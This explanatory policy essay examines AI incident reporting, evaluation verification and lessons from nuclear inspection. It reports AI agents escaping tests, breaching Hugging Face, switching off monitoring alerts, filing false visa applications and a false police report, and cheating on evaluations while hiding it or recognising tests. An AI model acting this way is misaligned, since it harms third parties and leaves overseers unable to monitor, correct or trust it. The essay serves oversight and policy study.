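The date a developer learned of an incident is the hardest fact to establish, because it usually comes from the developer. *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, from the Polish broadcaster RMF24, says that Anthropic detected its incidents in late September. In one of them, a model sent a false murder report to the Philadelphia police. But *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, from the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, says that Anthropic hid the false report from the police for more than two months. If RMF24 is right, Anthropic had not noticed the report for most of that time. An investigator would need the company's internal records to tell which account is true.

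### Why California's law did not require a report

California said that the Hugging Face breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in September. Nobody had died or been injured, and there was no sign of damage approaching $1 billion.

KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That claim seems too broad, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. If the agents deceived OpenAI to get past its controls, the deception clause might have applied, provided the risk of catastrophe had also risen enough.

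A report under SB 53 would have added little in this case. The 15-day deadline, counted from 21 July, would have fallen on 5 August, two weeks after the public learned of OpenAI's role. The duty would matter more for an incident that no outsider notices.

One such incident may fit the law better. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. That resembles the conduct in the deception clause, and the agents were doing real work, not taking part in a staged test. But a lawyer could dispute whether the agents used "deceptive techniques" and whether the risk of catastrophe rose. Because California keeps incident reports confidential, the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

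### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which is specific to AI.

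The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI "recently admitted" losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents by the time of the suit. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had publicly reported about a third of them.

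OpenAI itself reported the 80 incidents, and nobody has separately confirmed them as attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Some may have been as minor as an agent briefly reaching a website it should not have, so the figure does not mean 80 successful cyberattacks. The gap between 27 and 80 doesn't show that OpenAI broke a reporting law, because no general law required it to publish every loss of control. No court has yet tested any of these claims.

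The gap also doesn't account for incidents that OpenAI failed to notice, so the true total could be higher than 80. The Norwegian study could compare inspectors' findings with firms' self-audits, but here both numbers come from OpenAI. If they are accurate, they show how much the company told the public voluntarily and how much more it told an investigator with a subpoena.

Bonta's office says it still doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state also accuses OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing its investigations, Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’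 summer hacking spree*.

OpenAI disputes this account. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, its spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. He said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified, and that the company would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. OpenAI has also published technical and independent reports on the July breach. On 16 September it adopted a policy of leaning towards disclosure "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

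OpenAI has a point about being singled out. When KQED wrote about the breach in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped a test. Google DeepMind, Meta and the others may have had no such incidents, or may not have disclosed them. A government that sues only companies that disclose increases what a firm loses by reporting, which is r in the inequality for firms. Other developers' lawyers will have noticed that OpenAI's own answer to investigators became one of the main headlines against it.

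But the suit could also make silence riskier, because Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and withholding information as well as running unsafe tests. The direct fines are small. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so if a court found that both named OpenAI companies committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, they would owe $400,000 in total. A court could count violations differently. The state also wants a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models, and it wants any profits from the alleged misconduct. Either could cost far more than the fines.

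### Where did reporting break down?

Gaps in the rules were the first obstacle to reporting. The Hugging Face breach did not meet California's definition of a reportable incident, no general federal law covered the visa applications, and Australia was only beginning to consider a duty to report AI incidents.

A wider definition still would not have produced prompt reports, because all three incidents had ended or were months old before the developer noticed. OpenAI says it learned of the July breach from Hugging Face, which had already shut the agents out. OpenAI took between one and three months to notice the access to the Australian portal. Anthropic took about four months to detect the May visa application, if RMF24's date is right.

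Poor monitoring may not be the whole explanation. The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the July attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI would need better monitoring if it missed the signs, but ignoring them would be closer to concealment and would call for a penalty. The state had subpoena powers, but its complaint leaves open which happened.

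The Australian case is the clearest example of a developer that knew about an incident and did not promptly tell the government concerned. OpenAI reported the incident between two and six weeks after discovering it. The company may have spent that time working out what the agent had done. The EU's code allows time for such investigation by requiring a first report within days and updates later. Reuters finds that OpenAI and other firms often disclosed such incidents weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

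When a report did arrive, the recipient had little to check it against, except in the Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face kept its own records, from which its investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. A government that received accounts from both OpenAI and Hugging Face could compare them, as the IAEA compares what one plant shipped with what another received. For most of the other 80 incidents, the state seems to have only what OpenAI chose to send.

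The last way reporting can fail is that the recipient believes a report but does nothing. Governments did respond to these incidents, but the cases were few and well publicised, so the response is poor evidence of how an office would handle a steady flow of confidential reports. OpenAI itself was slow to act on a warning on 20 September, when an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

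### What governments did next

President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, on 4 October. After the Anthropic incidents, RMF24 reported, the task force told developers to report security incidents immediately and repair the harm. It called this "not optional" and said it would not tolerate late reports, but it named no penalty for failing to report and no way of checking whether companies complied.

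The statement also seems to have created no legal duty. About a week later, the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as a reason it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. This suggests that reporting was not already mandatory. A public warning from the White House may still influence a large company that wants the government's goodwill, but it will have less effect on a company whose incident nobody else knows about.

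Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and did not discuss new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defence official and one of its leaders, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches. The 120 days end in mid-February 2027.

Australia ordered an urgent review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. On reporting, the government has agreed only to consider a duty to notify it within a set time. It will also consider requiring developers to allow independent assessments of their models. Albanese also announced a new AI safety regulator. The review recommended that officials consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. If Australia adopts both the offence and the reporting duty, developers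 could incriminate themselves by reporting. Lawmakers would then have to decide whether prompt reporting counts in a developer's favour, as it does for pilots who report their mistakes to NASA.

California has the most detailed plan. On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom asked two state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In their report, dated 16 November, the agencies proposed widening the set of reportable incidents and cutting the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). They also proposed extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, who may speak more freely than people who depend on the company for a salary.

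The other main proposal is independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, which the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says would be compulsory. Licensed organisations, possibly assigned by the state, would send regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Regulators could then compare a developer's incident reports with the testers' findings. None of this binds anyone until the legislature passes it, and members could introduce bills from 7 December.

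### Which incidents would the new rules catch?

The table applies four proposals to the three incidents and to the escape of 20 September. Two of them are the AI Incident Reporting Act, now before Congress, and the change to California's law that OpenAI suggested in August. The entries are judgements, because the governments have not settled their definitions and thresholds.

| | OpenAI's suggested amendment | AI Incident Reporting Act (7 days) | California's November report (48 hours) | Australia's review (no deadline yet) |
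|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Yes | Probably, as an attempt to evade oversight | Yes | Only if the duty covers victims abroad |
| Australian portal | Unclear, since the victim was not a company | Probably, for the same reason | Probably | Yes |
| Visa applications | Probably not, since the web page was public | Doubtful | Depends on the definition of lost control | Probably, as improper behaviour |
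| Escape of 20 September | Probably not | Probably | Probably | Depends on whether it covers tests abroad |

The Super Intelligence Force's demand would appear to cover all four.

The visa applications are the hardest case for a reporting rule. They did no damage and the model broke into nothing, so a rule that depends on damage or intrusion would miss them. They were still a warning, because a model under test was acting on a real government website without anyone at Anthropic noticing.

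Lawmakers could instead require a report whenever a model under test acts, without authorisation, on a system outside the test environment. Engineers could check this against network records, which would leave less room for argument than SB 53's standard of increased risk. The rule would exclude the staged misbehaviour that developers provoke inside a sandbox every day, so it would not need a broad exception for evaluations. It would not work for agents that already have permission to use the internet, such as those a company uses for its own research. For them, the trigger would have to depend on what they did online.

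This rule would produce more reports, but probably a manageable number. If five developers each had 80 incidents a year, the recipient would get 400 reports, or about eight a week. By comparison, American banks file roughly 13,000 suspicious activity reports a day.

A 48-hour deadline would have brought the Australian report forward by two to six weeks, but the access was at least a month old when OpenAI discovered it. Only better monitoring, which OpenAI's amendment would require, could shorten the time to discovery. Regulators would also have to check that the monitoring works, since OpenAI's own agents were able to switch some of it off.

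A report to California would not necessarily have warned Australia, because SB 53 doesn't require anyone to tell the victim. Hugging Face noticed the July breach itself, but a smaller organisation might not have. A duty to notify the victim directly would let the victim close the gap in its defences, search its own records and tell the government what it found. Officials would then have an account that the developer did not write.

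## Can a reported AI evaluation result be verified?

California's plan for independent testers assumes that a second team can check what a developer reports about its model. This works for plutonium because the amount stays the same whoever weighs it, and two competent laboratories should agree to within a fraction of a percent. An AI model's hacking skill is not a fixed quantity like this. Its test score depends on how testers mark the results and on elicitation, which covers the prompting, tools, training and computing effort they use to bring out what the model can do.

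### Three answers from one set of runs

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. But METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another it put code into its trial submissions to learn about the secret tests used for marking.

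The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Each rule has a fault. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data on several long tasks, which helps explain the very wide range in the second row. METR did not call any of the figures robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other test scores. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so METR's conclusion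 depended partly on the developer's own evidence.

A rule about cheating helps only if testers notice the cheating. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for it in tests of hacking ability, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked had tried to cheat. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit it, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes a result. Even so, it claims only that "to the best of our knowledge" no model has cheated successfully.

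### Two scores on one day

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with the other. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can remember between moves. With the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write down. The other harness kept its private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the history when it grew too long.

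Memory affected the score far more than reasoning effort did. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent on the second harness, 34 points above its best score on the standard one. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent after staff turned on the same two memory features.

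Both of Astra's scores are correct, but a reader who sees only one can easily misuse it. Many people compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness, so the like-for-like gain is smaller but still very large.

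A government that wants to know how dangerous a model could be needs the score from the best available harness, because a criminal could use that harness too. Developers have good reason to look for it when a high score is good advertising, as on a puzzle test, and OpenAI cited the 99.9 percent score in its launch announcement. They have less reason to keep looking when a high score could delay a launch, as on a test of help with biological weapons. A low score could then be correct for the harness used even though the model can do much more with a better one. The better harness may also be harder to check. Astra's preserved reasoning that ARC Prize could not see.

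### Models that recognise a test

IAEA inspectors choose containers at random so that the operator cannot know which ones to prepare. AI testers have a further problem, because the model itself may detect the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether records of conversations and coding work came from a test (413 records) or from real use (333 records). Given one record of each kind, the models would have picked out the test between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model from each of three companies did best.

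The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behaved much the same when they said they were being tested. But *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed passages about being tested and decreased when they inserted such passages. The size of the effect probably varies between models and tests, so a good score alone doesn't show whether the model would behave as well in real use.

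Testers sometimes decline to draw a conclusion because the model appears to recognize that it is being tested. Ivanov quotes Anthropic's published account of one such case, in which Apollo Research, another evaluator, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Apollo found no flagrant misconduct, but the model remarked so often on seeming to be in a test that Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. A developer could have reported only that the tests found no flagrant misconduct, which would have been true but misleading.

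More realistic tests help. AISI built one that imitates a coding agent working inside an AI company, and the models suspected they were being tested much less often. However, Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to get better at concealing their suspicions. If so, fewer remarks about testing could mean that the test is more realistic or that the models are hiding their suspicions better.

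### What a checkable report would contain

These cases suggest six things that a developer should include with a score.

| Item | What to report | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact saved version, with a digital fingerprint of its weights | The developer tests an early version and releases or uses another |
| Safeguards | Which filters, refusals and monitors were on | A low score may come from a filter that a thief could remove |
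| Elicitation effort | Harness, tools, prompts, reasoning effort, extra training, budget and number of attempts | Nobody can tell a 62.7 percent set-up from a 99.9 percent one |
| Scoring rule | How testers treat cheating and partial answers, fixed in advance | The developer can choose between 11.3 and 270 hours after seeing both |
| Raw logs | Every action and answer, with the model's reasoning where available | A checker cannot look for cheating or signs that the model recognised the test |
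| Failed runs | All runs, including those that crashed or that testers discarded | The developer can report only the runs it likes |

A developer that runs a test only a few times can honestly report finding no problem even when one exists. In July 2026 Britain's AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. If each run carried the average risk, there was about a 65 percent chance that five runs would include no such action (0.918^5).

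A checker who has the raw logs can re-score the same answers under a different rule without access to the model. METR, for example, calculated all three of its time horizons from one set of runs. Elicitation is harder to check because the checker has to run the model with other harnesses. Logs of a test on biological weapons could also help someone build such a weapon, so developers would have to send them to the government in confidence.

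Even a report with all six items shows only that the model could do at least this much with this amount of effort. To establish the most it could do, testers would have to rule out every better harness, including those nobody has invented yet. Inspectors have a similar problem when they try to rule out an undeclared warehouse, but they only have to consider warehouses that exist at the time of the search.

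### Accounting for computing power

Developers train large models on physical chips, which inspectors can count. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a hardware inventory report as the closest equivalent to a nuclear stock list. The report would be a confidential list of the chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment in a data centre. Inspectors could compare serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records, much as the IAEA matches shipments with receipts. Krawec rates the idea as hard to carry out soon because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

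Inspectors could also try to balance the work the chips do. Let

U = C − D

where C is the number of operations the chips performed in a period, D is the number used by the jobs the company declared, and U is the computing power unaccounted for. A large U might point to a training run that the company left out.

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second. Over 90 days they could perform at most 7.8 × 10^26 operations. Inspectors estimate how many operations the company used from electricity use and other records, with a standard deviation of 5 percent of the maximum, or 3.9 × 10^25 operations. If they accept false alarms 5 percent of the time, they should investigate when their estimate exceeds the company's reported use by more than 6.4 × 10^25 operations.

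| Size of data centre | Hidden training run | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | 10^26 operations, California's threshold | 82% |
| 100,000 chips | 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold | 8% |
| 1 million chips | 10^26 operations | 8% |

The error in measuring a site's computing grows with the size of the site, as with material unaccounted for (MUF) at a large reprocessing plant. Chips that securely logged their own work could greatly reduce this error. Inspectors would need these logs from the start, because they cannot remeasure last month's computing as they can reweigh a can of plutonium.

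A perfect balance would still miss several things:

- **Undeclared chips:** a smuggled chip in an undeclared building appears in neither C nor D.
- **Stolen models:** a thief can copy a model's weights without removing anything from the data centre.
- **Mislabelled work:** a company could declare a training run as customer service. California's panel of experts wants developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, CalMatters reports, but the company would decide which jobs to count.
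- **Better methods:** as algorithms improve, a developer can train an equally capable model with fewer operations, and a new harness can raise a finished model's score with no further training.

Accounting for computing power could help show whether a developer has declared all its largest training runs, but it cannot confirm what the resulting models can do.

### Four ways to check a score

| | Access | Independence | Cost | Practice in late 2026 |
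|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the test | Usually the finished model, through an online connection | High if the tester has its own tasks and money | About $17,000 to $50,000 for each ARC-AGI-3 run of Astra | Common before and after launches |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal models, records and staff, within agreed limits | The developer picks them and negotiates the terms | Small teams on site for weeks or months | Pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI |
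| Government institutes | Voluntary in Britain; the EU can demand it | No need for the developer's business | Public money, expert staff and secure systems | AISI tests many models; the EU's powers are new |
| Licensed auditors | Set by law | Depends on who assigns and pays them | Fees, probably paid by developers | Proposed in California; Illinois will require audits from 2028 |

Rerunning a test is the most direct way to check a reported number. ARC Prize keeps some of its games private, so a developer cannot train a model on the answers. But reruns become expensive when testers vary the set-up. ARC Prize tried six levels of reasoning effort on each harness, and the 12 runs it lists for Astra cost about $359,000 in total.

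Rerunning an evaluation may also require the developer's permission. OpenAI gave METR access to a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards and to the model's reasoning. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI reviewed its post before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that depended on non-public information. METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

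Government institutes don't depend on developers for business, but they may still need their cooperation. AISI, for example, did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Testing also carries risks, as AISI's July incident showed. An institute that tests dangerous models should have to report its own accidents too.

### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is not neutral, since it wants to do embedded evaluations itself, but METR's experience supports the argument. In its June evaluation, METR was somewhat reassured by OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, but warned that outsiders without deep access to the company's systems could not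 tell whether models were merely learning to evade the monitors. The breach began less than two weeks later, and OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face.

Embedded evaluators could also check whether a report is complete. An evaluator who can see the company's list of experiments may notice a bad result that the company never reported. How much evaluators can see depends on their contract, and the two main pilots differ on this.

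In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, six METR employees have desks at the company and can use roughly the same internal tools as its risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legal advice or, in general, the design of the models. Anthropic can remove only passages that fall into narrow categories agreed in advance from their reports, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

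OpenAI announced its pilot in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. It covers four organisations with narrower tasks:

- Apollo Research has six people there for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
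- METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Goodfire will analyse models as they train (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says the pilot falls short of that because only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the access, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds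 Good Evaluators* (2026), agrees that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge, but he praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced the company to admit them.

Employees will also say little to evaluators if they fear for their jobs. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the company dismissed them for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but in either case a clear rule on what staff may tell evaluators would protect both employees and trade secrets.

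Anthropic's terms for METR are the stronger of the two, but Anthropic could still withdraw them. It is also paying another evaluator, Accenture, directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

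### Who should choose the auditor?

Even a non-profit auditor can depend on a developer's goodwill. Rif Saurous, who works at the non-profit METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that they will want to keep working with the auditors. This is unusually good evidence because the remark went against METR's own interests.

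According to CalMatters, California's panel proposed that the state license auditors and have the power to revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or technical skill. The state would also consider assigning auditors to developers. An assigned auditor could report unfavourable findings without losing the next contract, although it might still want work from the same developer outside the audit system.

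The experiment with polluting plants in Gujarat gives some reason to expect that assigning auditors would help, though it tested assignment together with central payment and back-checks. According to CalMatters, developers would pay the auditors' fees under the California plan, plus a surcharge to fund a public computing service. The plan would be stronger if the surcharge also paid for back-checks. For example, the state could have a second auditor repeat a random fifth of the test tasks with the first auditor's harness and scoring rule, then compare the results. It could also ask the second auditor to try its own harness on a few more tasks, since an exact repeat would miss the same hidden abilities as the first test.

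Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other organisations have comparable experience. If the state disqualified every auditor with a recent contract with an AI developer, it might have nobody left to assign.

### Which nuclear lessons carry over?

Researchers disagree about how much AI governance can borrow from nuclear inspection. Baker (2023), who is among the more optimistic, finds in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control have had no known major failures, though weaker predecessors did. A violation that nobody discovered would not appear in that record. Baker also argues that, with preparation, verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed.

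Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that comparing AI to nuclear technology is misleading. They point out that AI has far more uses, and no ingredient that governments can withhold the way they withhold plutonium. They add that the strategic value of AI rises by degrees, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't.

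Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and concluded that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful even where the two differ. The comparison can supply concepts, warn against methods that won't work, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These are fair reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't give an inspector a way to check a report, so the practical lessons need to be judged separately.

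Baker proposes verification through mechanisms built into advanced chips, with inspections to check for tampering. Horowitz and Kahn reply that smugglers have already moved advanced chips past export controls. Smuggling is a strong objection to keeping chips out of a country, but a weaker one to counting them in data centres that companies declare. Counting chips works for the largest declared sites, provided engineers can develop chip mechanisms that are secure and protect companies' secrets.

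The lesson of measuring the dangerous thing directly does not carry over well to AI evaluations. One of Baker's example rules would stop a training run once a model's hacking ability reached a set level on "some objective benchmark". A chip might prove that a company ran the benchmark on a particular model, but it could not prove that the company used the best harness or that the model had failed to recognise the test.

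Horowitz and Kahn are largely right about setting a threshold amount. The IAEA can define a significant quantity of plutonium because a bomb needs a certain mass. A threshold of 10^26 operations has no such physical basis, and better algorithms make it less meaningful each year. It is still convenient for deciding which companies must report, if legislators keep revising it.

An AI reporting regime can begin with limited powers and be strengthened later, but it should give the recipient of the reports some power to verify them from the start. Baker observes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. But the yearly biological weapons forms have stayed weak, and nuclear inspection became much stronger only after it failed in Iraq.

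**Comparing several sources** is the most transferable lesson from nuclear safeguards, because it does not depend on the physics of uranium. Krawec examined 24 IAEA tools and judged an open-source database among the easiest to copy. The database gathers news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the entries against what states have declared. Independent researchers could build one for AI without permission from any government or company. It would contain little about what companies do in private, but the recipient of a developer's confidential report could use it to find contradictions between the report and the developer's public claims.

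Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on standards bodies, such as the one that coordinates civil aviation. Such a body would be well suited to deciding what an evaluation report must contain, including how testers should treat cheating and which harnesses they should try. A government would still need inspectors or embedded evaluators to find out whether a developer had left a model out of its reports.
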